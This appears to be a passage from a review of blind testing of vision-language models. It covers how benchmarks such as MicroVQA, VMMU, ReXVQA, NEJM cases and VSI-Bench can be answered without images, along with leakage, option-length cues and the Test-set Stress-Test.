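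Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the dataset, which may be a sign of leakage. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models learn a dataset's patterns from its public training questions and from test questions that leaked into their training data. The prompts for all six benchmarks in their main comparison named the dataset, so this effect may have contributed to the high blind scores there.

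The name could also help by indicating that the question is from a test, which may make the model less likely to refuse, and, for MicroVQA, that the subject is microscopy. A tester could check this by using the name of a different microscopy dataset or an invented one. If those names helped as much as the real one, memory of MicroVQA would not be the reason.

*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) has 2,548 multiple-choice questions in Vietnamese, taken mainly from national school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests. The questions and answers come from public sources, so leakage is a serious possibility. Each item is normally a single picture containing both the text and a diagram, chart or traffic scene. For the blind test, the researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to transcribe the text and left out the visual part.

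They tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o3. Average accuracy was 72.7% with the visual part and 51.5% without it, compared with a chance level of 25.9%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.0% without the visual part. All five models were right on 497 questions, or 19.5% of the benchmark, compared with about three questions expected if they had guessed independently.

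Dang and colleagues had also used o3 and human reviewers to label questions that could be answered from the text alone, and found only 185 (7.3%). After correction for guessing, the share of questions whose answers the models knew from the text is about 34%. Some of the difference comes from models ruling out options, which can raise their scores even when they don't know the answer. Reviewers who look only for questions whose text fully determines the answer will miss many whose text helps a blind model.

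The researchers sorted two models' explanations to find out where the correct answers came from. Of Gemini 3 Pro's replies, 78% used knowledge of the subject or ruled out implausible options, and 68% of these were correct. About 10% of its replies (253) included a claim to remember the question from an exam. Only 54% of those were correct, a lower share than for its replies overall. None of Claude Sonnet 4's replies included a claim to remember the question.

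Dang and colleagues then checked the 253 claims against the original exams and found 56 exact matches. They report that removing these questions changed average accuracy by only 0.06 points, but they measured this with the images, so it is weak evidence about blind accuracy. A simple calculation shows that even if Gemini 3 Pro had answered all 56 correctly without the visual part, removing them would lower its blind score only from 64.0% to 63.2%.

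This is good evidence that the questions Gemini 3 Pro described as remembered don't explain its blind score. It is weaker evidence against leakage in general, because a model's explanation doesn't reliably show how it got the answer. A model that has memorized an answer may still explain it by ruling out the other options. Asadi and colleagues found that models often justify correct blind answers with details of images they never received.

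Dang and colleagues also found that in 42% of the errors the five models made with the visual part included, the model gave the same wrong answer as it had without it. Random blind answers to four-option questions would match about 25% of the time. The researchers take the repeated answers as a sign that the models kept their first guess and disregarded the picture. Some probably did, but a model can also misread a diagram and arrive at the same answer.

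*KMMMU* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Korean exam questions, includes a more direct test of memorization. Three frontier models received the image and the first 35% of a question, and had to write the rest. A model that has memorized the question should be able to continue it nearly word for word. In a second run, the prompt also gave the name and year of the exam. In both runs, the models mostly refused or wrote text that did not closely match the original. Gemini 3 Flash tried more often than the other two and came somewhat closer.

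These results are evidence against widespread word-for-word memorization, but a model may remember that a question's answer is "copper sulfate" without being able to recite the question. The many refusals also hide anything those models remembered. The test covered only questions longer than 150 tokens, since shorter ones often begin with standard instructions that give a model too little to continue from.

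A tester could also compare a model's blind accuracy on exams held before and after its training data ends. The later questions can't have leaked into that data, so a clear drop in accuracy would suggest leakage, while similar scores would suggest that the model relies on knowledge and elimination. The tester would also need to check that the later exams weren't harder, for example by comparing students' scores on both sets.

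## Medical image benchmarks

Medical benchmarks were among those where the models in *Mirage* kept the most accuracy without images. One reason is that many medical questions include a case history, which may give the patient's age, symptoms and test results. If the patient has a fever and a productive cough, pneumonia is a sensible guess even without the X-ray.

Some questions include no patient history but are still easy to guess, because certain diseases are common and normal anatomy varies little. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière et al., 2026) gives examples from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two sets of questions about medical scans. One question is where the left renal vein connects, and the answer is the inferior vena cava in almost any patient. Another is what disease the right lung shows, and MedGemma answers "pneumonia" with or without the scan.

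Yes/no questions add to the problem because guessing gets about half of them right. Language models also write the answer options for some newer benchmarks, including ReXVQA, and may word right and wrong answers differently. That could help explain why a small text-only model did so well on ReXVQA after training, though it may have used other clues.

### Separating the question, the options and the image

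*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer when parts of a question are withheld. It used 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MedXpertQA-MM, the medical part of MMMU, and quiz cases from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each model answered with the complete question, without the image, without the question text, and with only the answer options. Random guessing would score about 22%.

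| Model | Options only | Image and options | Question and options | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 open configurations | 29.7% | 43.8% | 54.0% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 52.3% | 61.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.4% | 47.9% | 56.6% | 68.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 18.6% | 32.2% | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 27.5% | 29.5% | 35.4% | 37.5% |

Without the image, the open models scored only 8.7 points lower on average, keeping 79% of their above-chance score from the text alone. The drop was larger for stronger models, at 11.7 points for GPT-5.4 compared with 2.1 for the small Qwen3-VL-2B.

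Adding the image raised accuracy by 14.1 points when the models had only the options, compared with 8.7 when they also had the question, probably because the question and the image often support the same answer. If the history and the X-ray both suggest pneumonia, a model can answer from either one, so adding the X-ray changes few answers. A small gain from adding the image can therefore understate how much a model can get from it.

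Some of the 14.1 points may come from hints in the pictures, though. Wang and colleagues found 65 questions whose pictures contained text that gave away or strongly suggested the answer. They also erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 pictures, which lowered Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy by 3.75 points but hardly affected GPT-5.4's.

Models given only the options scored 7.6 points above chance on average, but the options in some benchmarks contain much stronger clues. On MedThinkVQA, which has several images per case, a small model that the researchers trained to choose from the options without the question or images scored 57.8%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

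### Repairing the options

Wang and colleagues used matched repairs to find out which clues in the options matter. They reworded a question's options to remove one clue, kept everything else as similar as possible, and compared accuracy on the two versions.

The largest set of repairs dealt with the length of the answer options. Suppose the correct option is "Pulmonary embolism" and the distractors are "COPD", "TB" and "Lung abscess". A model could answer correctly by picking the longest option. Spelling out COPD as "Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" removes this clue without changing what any option means.

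GPT-5.4 rewrote one or two distractors in each of 306 questions, making at least one of them five or more characters longer than the correct option. The correct option and the order of the options stayed the same. The researchers ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version, with the images included. Average accuracy was 6.6 points lower on the rewritten version. The models chose the rewritten distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched distractors 2.9 points less often.

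Lengthening a distractor might also make it more convincing for reasons other than length. To check this, the researchers shortened the correct options instead and showed the models only the options. The models then chose the correct option 6.8 points less often, compared with a change of 0.3 points on 21 questions where the text stayed the same. This supports the idea that length affects the models' choices, although shortening an option can also remove useful detail.

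Two other kinds of repair, each on 101 questions, had smaller effects. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points after the researchers repaired questions in which only the correct option had a phrase such as a location or direction. It fell by 3.5 points after they reworded distractors containing suspiciously absolute terms such as "always" or "only". Medical reviewers checked 150 of the repairs across the three sets and judged 142 valid, with minor concerns about the other eight.

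These results show that models use clues in the wording even when they have the image, which a blind test can't show. But option length explains little of the blind accuracy across the six benchmarks. The correct option is longer than every other option in 1,664 questions, or 22%. Even if the models lost 6.6 points on all of these, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.4 points. The effect also varied by model, with Qwen3.5-2B losing 10.7 points on the repaired questions and GPT-5.4 losing 1.8, a drop within sampling error.

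Wang and colleagues also combined filtering and repair to make MedQA-MM, a new benchmark of 1,000 questions. Average accuracy was 5.2% without the image and 12.3% with the options alone. Both scores are well below chance, which is at least 20% for the benchmarks that supplied the questions. This is probably because the researchers selected questions for difficulty and dependence on the image. Questions that models tend to get wrong without the image will produce low blind scores, and a model that makes different mistakes could score closer to chance.

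The new benchmark is also very hard when models are given the image. Average accuracy was 26.6% with the full input and slightly higher without the question text, at 28.5%. Some of this difficulty comes from faults in the benchmark. Medical experts examined 70 errors in a development sample and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or data. The benchmark has fewer text-only shortcuts than its sources, but a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean a model misread the image.

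### Journal cases without their images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a set of stress tests from Microsoft Research, looked more closely at the cases from NEJM and JAMA. They removed the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions:

| Model | JAMA, with image | JAMA, no image | NEJM, with image | NEJM, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% |
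| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% |

Without the images, GPT-5 lost only 3.7 points on JAMA but 13.3 on NEJM. Three clinicians likewise judged that most JAMA questions could be answered from the text and that NEJM depended more on the images. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (2023), many but not all NEJM cases add clinical context to the image and question.

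Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Many had almost no useful text beyond "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. GPT-5 still scored 37.7% without the images and 66.3% with them. The score without images is about 66 correct answers, compared with 35 expected from random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer, and refusals may also explain much of its large drop on the full NEJM set.

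Since these questions had no informative history, the researchers looked for clues in the options. As they replaced the distractors with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's blind accuracy fell steadily, from 37.7% with all four original distractors to 20.0% with none. With the images, the same change raised accuracy to 90.9%, because unrelated distractors are easy to rule out from the picture.

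Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned associations between questions and options, possibly from copies of the questions online. But if GPT-5 had only memorized which diagnoses were correct answers, it should have kept choosing them after the distractors changed. It may instead have recognized the whole set of options, which would be the only distinctive text in such a short question. It may also have used relationships among the options. For example, the correct diagnosis might share features with several distractors that the question writer chose to resemble it. The test does not distinguish between these explanations.

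In another test, the researchers took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a distractor correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they attribute to a brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would give the same answer to both versions of a question, so if it scored 83.3% on the originals, it could score at most 16.7% on the altered versions. GPT-5's 51.7% therefore shows that the new image often led it to the new correct answer.

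### Yes/no questions about chest X-rays

Models can score high on yes/no questions without the image, even when there is no case history and the options contain no clues. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using questions about whether an X-ray showed a finding such as pneumonia and some about sentences from X-ray reports.

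The first version of the paper covered nine systems and reported that a text-only model, MedGemma-27B-text, came within 5.7 points of the best VLM, Gemma-4-26B. The revised version leaves out GPT-5 and uses a slightly different set of 2,548 questions, on which MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% and Gemma-4-26B scored 68.8%. This 13.5-point gap replaces the earlier figure.

Neither difference is a good measure of how much the X-rays helped, because scores on yes/no questions depend heavily on the mix of correct answers. The text-only model answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on a set in which every finding was present. On another dataset, CheXpert, it scored 47.1%, less than the 52.9% it would have scored by always answering "no".

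Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and accuracy on those whose answer is "no". A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the mix. They also covered part of each X-ray with a black rectangle and counted how many correct answers changed. In one condition, the rectangle hid a region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. In the other, it hid an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the same place on the opposite side of the chest. These are the results for six of the eight systems:

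| System | Balanced accuracy | Answers changed, marked region | Answers changed, other region |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, image only | 66.0% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 63.4% | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.0% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 57.4% | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| MedGemma-27B-text, text only | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

The balanced accuracies are for questions that require the X-ray, although RAD-DINO, an image classifier, answered only the questions about findings. LLaVA-Med received the X-rays but answered "yes" whatever they showed. The other three VLMs in the table used the X-rays. Hiding the marked region changed more of their answers than hiding another region did, though the difference was small for Qwen3-VL.

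Swapping the X-rays gave clearer evidence. When the researchers replaced an X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct, these three VLMs and RAD-DINO changed about half of their correct answers. They changed only about a fifth when the same answer was correct for both patients. The difference suggests that the systems were responding to the finding, or at least to something that often accompanies it, such as a medical device.

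The models may have used the marked region even though most of their answers stayed the same when it was hidden. When two radiologists took the same test, hiding the region changed 38.4% of one's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. The X-ray often contains evidence elsewhere, and some of the marked regions did not cover the main site of the finding.

The mix of answers also matters when comparing radiologists with AI systems. On 200 cases with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. On another 80 cases, all with the answer "yes", three radiologists scored from 58.8% to 81.3%, the text-only model scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%.

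A run without the images can be equally misleading. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with noise or ordinary photographs, the three VLMs that used X-rays answered "no" to every question about a finding, as several VLMs did in the blind runs by Lan and colleagues. Their accuracy again depended only on the share of questions whose correct answer was "no".

### Removing text cues in RadImageNet-VQA

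Butsanets and colleagues tried to avoid these problems when they built RadImageNet-VQA, a benchmark of 9,000 questions about 1,000 CT and MRI images. The questions come from short templates and have no case histories. In multiple-choice questions about disease, the distractors are other diseases of the same body part, so knowing that the image shows a knee doesn't rule any of them out. These questions also include the option "no pathology seen", because some medical models tend to diagnose a disease whether or not the image shows one.

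The researchers gave several VLMs the questions without the images. On open-ended questions, the models scored 2% to 10%, compared with 11.5% to 33% on VQA-RAD and SLAKE. On multiple-choice questions they scored about 25%, the chance level, while on the medical part of MMMU they were clearly above chance. (VQA-RAD and SLAKE have no multiple-choice questions to compare.)

Examples from Butsanets and colleagues show that the benchmark still has some linguistic shortcuts, although they conclude that it has none. When a question names a body part, one model guesses a common disease of that part, such as osteoarthritis for the knee. Without the image, MedGemma-4B almost always chooses "no pathology seen". Always choosing that option would score 28.1% on the disease questions, since 28.1% of the images are normal. LLaVA-Med scored only 26.4% with the images.

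The blind results also leave out the yes/no questions. One group of these asks whether an image is abnormal, and 71.9% of the images are. Always answering "yes" would beat 11 of the 12 models tested with the images, including GPT-5 at 27.5%. The models may not have learned that "yes" is the more common answer, but one trained on similar questions could.

### Is a case history a shortcut?

Removing case histories makes a benchmark harder to answer without the image, but also less like medical practice. Butsanets and colleagues note that interpreting scans often involves medical context. A doctor who reads about a cough and fever can reasonably expect pneumonia before looking at the X-ray. If a model does the same, some of its blind accuracy reflects a legitimate medical skill.

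A made-up example shows how large this share can be. Suppose that 100 patients have the same history and 80 of them have pneumonia. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia every time, without looking at any X-rays, is right 80% of the time. If the X-rays point to the right answer for 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 90% of those without it, a doctor who follows the X-rays is right 90% of the time. The gap is only 10 points, even though the X-rays determined every diagnosis the second doctor made.

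A score of 80% on these patients doesn't show that a model can read X-rays, because a model can reach that score from the history alone. It could be evidence that the model can diagnose patients from their records, if real records contain the same information. To claim that a model reads images, a developer needs to show what the images added to the score.

Wang and colleagues accept that the same fact can be necessary evidence in one question and a shortcut in another. They recommend keeping context that a doctor would need and repairing or removing other clues. They also removed or generalized some less essential details, such as occupation, travel and ethnicity, in 302 questions. Average accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +0.3 points across four model families. They left the core medical content in place, so the experiment does not measure how much models rely on symptoms and test results,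 which are probably more important.

Reasoning from case histories, as doctors do, also explains only part of blind accuracy. Doctors don't get a list of options in which the correct diagnosis is the longest, and the 175 NEJM questions had no useful history. Adding the question text to the options raised average accuracy by 24.3 points in the six-benchmark comparison. That is a rough upper limit on what the histories contributed, since the question text can contain other clues.

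A benchmark can keep its case histories and still test whether a model uses the image if the wrong options fit the history as well as the correct diagnosis does. For a patient with a cough and fever, the options would be several likely lung infections that look different on an X-ray, rather than pneumonia and a broken rib.

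## Training a text-only model to find learnable patterns

An ordinary blind test uses a model as released, so it measures only what the model can already answer from the text. It misses patterns that the model could learn by training on the benchmark, or on other questions made the same way. For example, "2" is the answer to most of the counting questions in VSI-Bench. A model would not know this from general knowledge, but it can easily learn it by training on a few hundred of those questions.

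The question-only models of 2015 to 2017 found such patterns because VQA and Visual7W had large training sets. Most benchmarks for today's VLMs contain only test questions, so Brown and colleagues propose that developers train a text-only model on the test questions before releasing a benchmark. They call this the Test-set Stress-Test, or TsT.

### The Test-set Stress-Test

Training and testing a model on the same questions would only show that it can memorize answers. The stress test avoids this with cross-validation, a standard statistical method:

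1. Divide the questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Have the model answer the questions in the fifth fold, and score each answer.
4. Start again from the untrained model and hold out a different fold, until each fold has had its turn.

Every question then has a score from a model that was not trained on it. Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, an open language model from 2024, with LoRA. This method saves compute by adding a small number of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

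For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. VSI-Bench also has questions whose answer is a number, such as the length of a sofa in centimeters. Their score is mean relative accuracy, which gives partial credit for close answers. It checks the answer against ten error margins (5%, 10%, and so on up to 50%) and takes the share that the answer falls within. If a table is 100 cm long and the model answers 112, the 12% error is within eight of the ten margins, so the score is 0.8.

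Brown and colleagues call a question's held-out score its bias score, *s*(*x*), where *x* is the question. The mean of *s*(*x*) over all the questions is the TsT score of the benchmark. The gain is then

gain = TsT score − untrained model's score

A high bias score does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the benchmark. A model that gave the correct option a probability of 0.90 before training and 0.92 after could already answer the question. If the probability instead rose from 0.25 to 0.85, the model probably learned a pattern from the other questions.

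These results are from the paper's revised version and differ from those in the first. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained (TsT score) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | +21.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
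| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The large gains from training were on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates. Training hardly changed the score on MMMU, where GPT-4o's high blind score seems to come mostly from general knowledge.

But the result for MMMU depends on the measure. Training raised accuracy by 5.4 points when the option with the highest probability was counted as the model's answer. The two measures can disagree because a model may rank the right option first more often while giving it a lower probability on average. MMMU may therefore contain some learnable patterns, though far fewer than VSI-Bench.

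The number of questions could also affect the gains. Four fifths of MMMU's 847 multiple-choice questions gives only about 680 training examples, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Video-MME has 2,700 questions and gained only 4.1 points.

### The patterns behind the gains

Some of the patterns are simple. CV-Bench has questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is not the closer object in any of the 42 questions that mention one. A model can do well on these questions by choosing the book and avoiding the bookcase.

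*ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilt VSI-Bench with new annotations, includes an independent check of the original counting questions. The answer is "2" for 53% of them, and always answering "2" scores 62%, probably because near misses earn partial credit. If there are three chairs, for example, "2" is wrong by a third, which is within four of the ten error margins used for scoring. "2" is so common partly because VSI-Bench leaves out objects that occur only once in a scene, which makes it the smallest possible answer.

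Questions about size have a similar weakness. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench have an average longest dimension of 90.4 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. Beds average 216 cm, with a standard deviation of 17 cm. A model that has learned these averages can give a good estimate without the image. Other objects are harder to guess, such as ceiling lights, which average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm.

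In *Beyond 3D VQAs*, Yeh, Qian and colleagues (2026) put such averages in the prompt to test how much they help a model. They calculated the average size of each kind of object and of the rooms from VSI-Bench's own answers, then gave these figures to LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, an open VLM, along with the videos. Its score on object sizes rose from 0.47 to 0.64, and its score on room sizes rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

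The largest gain, from 0.14 to 0.61, was on questions about the distance between two objects. With the averages, the model beat VLM-3R, a model trained specially for spatial questions, which scored 0.49. This gain is odd because the averages were of sizes, but the typical room area of 20.5 square meters may have kept the model's guesses within a sensible range.

An ordinary blind test can miss patterns like these, so a developer might wrongly conclude that MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench require the image equally. The untrained model scored close to chance on both, with 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench. After training, it scored 29.5 and 39.1.

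Language models score low on both benchmarks before training, but for different reasons. Chen and colleagues built MMStar by removing questions that language models could answer from the text, which left questions with little in common. VSI-Bench repeats the same few kinds of question about similar rooms. One kind is about the order in which four objects first appear in a video. General knowledge wouldn't help a language model answer this, so it scores near chance without training. But some objects tend to appear early in these videos and others late, and a model can learn this from the other questions.

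### Simpler models for the same test

Brown and colleagues also tried a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers wrote a program to extract features from each question, such as the kind of object, the number of options, and the average answer for that object in the training folds. The forest uses these features instead of reading the question as a language model does, and it trains in seconds on an ordinary processor.

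The feature-based model scored 43.0% on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0% for giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. On CV-Bench it scored 56.1%, compared with 41.8% for random guessing. Its main advantage is that developers can see which features matter. For questions about object size, the average size of that kind of object accounted for almost 97% of the total importance of the features. A developer can then remove questions about dishwashers, for example, or find dishwashers of more unusual sizes. The drawback is that someone has to write new features for each benchmark, which would be difficult for one as varied as MMMU.

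He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, studied benchmarks that test whether a VLM recognizes that an image does not contain the answer to a question. They ran the questions and options through Qwen2.5-VL-7B without the image, took the model's internal vector at the end of each prompt, and trained a small neural network to predict from it whether the question was answerable. The wording alone was often enough to predict this, with the network right 90.2% of the time on MM-UPD and 68.7% of the time on TUBench in five-fold cross-validation.

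The same network was right only 48.2% of the time on VAD-R, He and Chen's own benchmark, in which half the questions are unanswerable. But while building VAD-R, they had removed predictable questions using a network of this kind and vectors from the same model. A different text-only model might still find patterns in the remaining questions.

### Label leakage and questions about the same scene

Cross-validation can overstate what a model could learn if information about the held-out answers gets into the test. One way this happens is label leakage, in which a feature depends on the correct answer to the question that the model is trying to predict. (This is different from benchmark questions leaking into a VLM's training data.)

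Suppose a question asks whether a chair or a book is closer. The forest can fairly be given two numbers, how often chairs were closer in the training folds and how often books were. Giving it the training-fold frequency of the correct answer would be unfair, because the program has to look up the correct answer to choose the number, and the forest might then predict the answer from that number.

Brown and colleagues excluded such features from their reported scores. They also suggest checking for them by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and recalculating the features. If any feature changes, it contains information about the answers.

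A subtler problem is that VSI-Bench has many questions about each scene. If the folds are random, the answer to a training question may show that the sofa appears before the lamp in a particular video. That helps the model with a held-out question about the same video, but not with questions about other videos. Grouped folds prevent this by keeping all the questions about a scene in the same fold.

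With grouped folds, the forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, mostly because it did worse on questions about the order in which objects appear. Its advantage over guessing the most frequent answers fell by almost half, from 9.0 points to 4.8. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it learned applied to new scenes. On CV-Bench, grouping questions by image lowered the forest's score by only 0.4 points.

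### Sensitivity to settings

The TsT score on VSI-Bench was stable, staying between 42.6 and 42.8 when Brown and colleagues repeated the training with the same settings. The gain on CV-Bench is less certain, ranging from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs and different divisions into folds.

The gain on CV-Bench also depends on the scoring rule. Before training, Qwen2-7B often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues treated these replies as random guesses, which produces the 13.1-point gain in the table. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points, but some of that would come from learning to answer with a letter, so treating them as guesses is more cautious.

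The bias scores of individual questions, and therefore the questions a developer would prune, depend heavily on the model. When the researchers replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, the correlation between the two rankings of questions was 0.58, and about 60% of the top 1,000 questions were the same. The overlap between the language model and the random forest was much smaller. Their lists of 200 questions to remove had only about 19 in common. Part of the difference may come from ranking the language model's questions by gain and the forest's by bias score.

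A small gain does not prove that a benchmark has no learnable patterns, since a stronger model or longer training might find more. For this reason, Brown and colleagues describe the TsT score as a lower bound.

### Training a VLM on similar questions

The stress test uses the test questions, which model developers are not supposed to train on. To find out whether a model could learn the same patterns legitimately, Brown and colleagues made 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates. The scenes came from the training portions of the three collections of indoor scans behind VSI-Bench, so none of the test questions were included. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B, an open VLM for video, on the new questions and tested it on VSI-Bench:

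| LLaVA-Video-7B | Without video | With video | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.9 | 36.7 | 10.8 |
| After training | 44.7 | 57.1 | 12.4 |
| Change | +18.8 | +20.4 | +1.6 |

The model's score without video rose by nearly as much as its score with video, and the gap between the two grew by only 1.6 points. The higher score with video is therefore weak evidence that the model had become much better at judging space.

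The result shows that a model could have made most of the 20.4-point gain without getting better at using the video, so the gain is weak evidence of better vision. It does not show that 18.8 of those points came from shortcuts. A model that can guess the size of a bed without the video may still measure it from the video when it has one, and its score would be the same either way. Some of the improvement in both columns may also come from learning to give answers in the right format.

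The trained VLM, LLaVA-Video-7B, has a blind score of 44.7, close to the TsT score of 42.7. The two models are related, since LLaVA-Video-7B has a Qwen2 backbone, but the scoring rules for multiple-choice questions differ. The similar scores suggest that most of the patterns come from how VSI-Bench's questions were made, rather than from which questions happened to be selected for the test.

### A text-only model for chest X-rays

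ReXVQA, the chest X-ray benchmark, has a public training set of 572,952 questions, so there is no need to train on its test questions. Asadi and colleagues used 100,000 of these, without the X-rays, to train the text-only model that beat leading VLMs and radiologists on held-out questions.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model by current standards, with about 3 billion parameters. Alibaba released it in September 2024, about nine months before ReXVQA came out, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the benchmark. The researchers trained it with LoRA on a single desktop computer, for three passes through the questions. They then tested it on ReXVQA's public test set and on a private one that the benchmark's developers had kept back for independent evaluation. The model also wrote explanations that described the X-rays convincingly, although it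 was never given any images.

Asadi and colleagues attribute the text-only model's success to hidden cues in the questions and to the structure of the benchmark, but they do not identify particular cues. Patterns in the training questions probably carry over to the test because of how Pal and colleagues built ReXVQA. GPT-4o wrote both sets of questions, so any pattern in how it words the options would appear in both. The mix of tasks is also almost the same. Questions about which finding is absent make up 36.5% of the training set and 37.6% of the private test set.

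Radiologists reviewed samples of the questions for clinical quality, factual correctness and agreement with the X-ray. These checks would catch a false statement, but a medically accurate question can still have a correct option that stands out. In *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, Tangermann quotes Asadi calling ReXVQA "one of the best and most comprehensive benchmarks for chest radiology".

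Some of the model's score could come from learning how common different findings are, or which ones usually occur together, rather than from quirks of the benchmark. Subtracting the score of Qwen2.5-3B before training, as in the stress test, would show how much the model gained from the training questions, but not which kind of information it learned.

The human scores that Pal and colleagues published come from residents, doctors still in training, and average 70.9%. If these residents were the radiologists in the comparison, beating them by more than 10% on average would put the text-only model above about 78%, or above about 81% if the figure means percentage points. Both thresholds exceed the best resident's 77.3%, but with only 200 cases that score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could be small.

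The text-only model was also trained on 100,000 practice questions with answers, which the residents did not have and the VLMs may not have had either. A fairer test of what the X-rays contribute would be to train a VLM on the same questions with the images and compare it with the text-only model.

### Whether evaluated models learn the patterns

A developer could object that the stress test is unfair because Qwen2-7B trained on four fifths of the answer key, while a model under evaluation sees none of it. Brown and colleagues agree that the TsT score does not estimate how an ordinary model would do. For example, a score of 42.7 on VSI-Bench does not mean that GPT-4o could get 42.7 without the videos.

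They reply that a model does not need the answer key if it trains on data made by the same process. The experiment with 10,000 new questions shows that this can happen, and the scores of existing models are evidence that it already has. Cambrian-S, a VLM designed for spatial reasoning in video, scored 46.9 on VSI-Bench without the videos, higher than the model Brown and colleagues trained for the purpose. Five general-purpose VLMs in the same comparison scored from 25.9 to 32.5.

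Other spatial models also seem to have learned patterns that suit VSI-Bench. Yeh and colleagues report that two of them, SpaceR-7B and ViLaSR-7B, scored 14.2% and 12.7% higher on VSI-Bench than the models they were built from, while scores on other spatial benchmarks fell by as much as 7.7%. *ReVSI* tests this more directly. For counting questions, it removes every frame that contains the object, so that the right answer becomes zero. Models trained on spatial data often reported objects that were no longer there.

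Some VLMs train on VSI-590K, a large set of questions similar to those in VSI-Bench. *Cambrian-P* (2026) cites this similarity as a reason its model gained less on ReVSI than on VSI-Bench. *Annotations as Rollouts* (2026) reports that Video-ORA, another model trained on VSI-590K, scored 14.9 points lower on ReVSI than on VSI-Bench, while its base model scored 6.3 points lower. ReVSI corrects wrong answers in VSI-Bench, so some of Video-ORA's extra drop may come from having learned those errors. Video-ORA still scored higher than its base model on ReVSI, which suggests that it also learned something useful.

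*SIMS-V* (2025) makes a stronger claim for this kind of training. It trained two VLMs on simulated data built specifically for VSI-Bench, and they improved by 7.7 and 5.4 points on a version of the benchmark from which Brown and colleagues had removed many guessable questions. The paper takes these gains as confirmation that the models learned to reason about what they saw. But even on that version, LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score rose by 11.7 points after training on the 10,000 template questions. Without blind scores for the SIMS-V models, patterns in the answers remain a possible explanation for their gains.

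The objection is stronger when no similar training data exists. The stress test can find accidental patterns in one set of test questions that a model could not learn without seeing those questions or their answers. Where training questions from the same source are available, as with ReXVQA, a developer can run both tests. Patterns that appear only when the model trains on the test questions are less likely to affect published scores, at least until the questions leak.

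## What a high or low blind score shows

A blind score doesn't show how a model answers when it has the image, although the strongest claims about blind tests rest on that inference. Comparing the model's answers with and without the image, question by question, shows why the inference fails.

### Four possible results for each question

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions with and without the images. These counts are invented:

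| | Right without image | Wrong without image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with image** | 400 | 300 |
| **Wrong with image** | 50 | 250 |

Sighted accuracy is 70%, blind accuracy is 45%, and the vision-blind gap is 25 points.

The 300 questions that the model got right only with the image are the best evidence that the pictures helped. The model may have guessed some of these correctly by luck, and it may have refused to answer others without a picture. But if the pictures made no difference, this number would be close to the 50 questions that the model got right only without the image.

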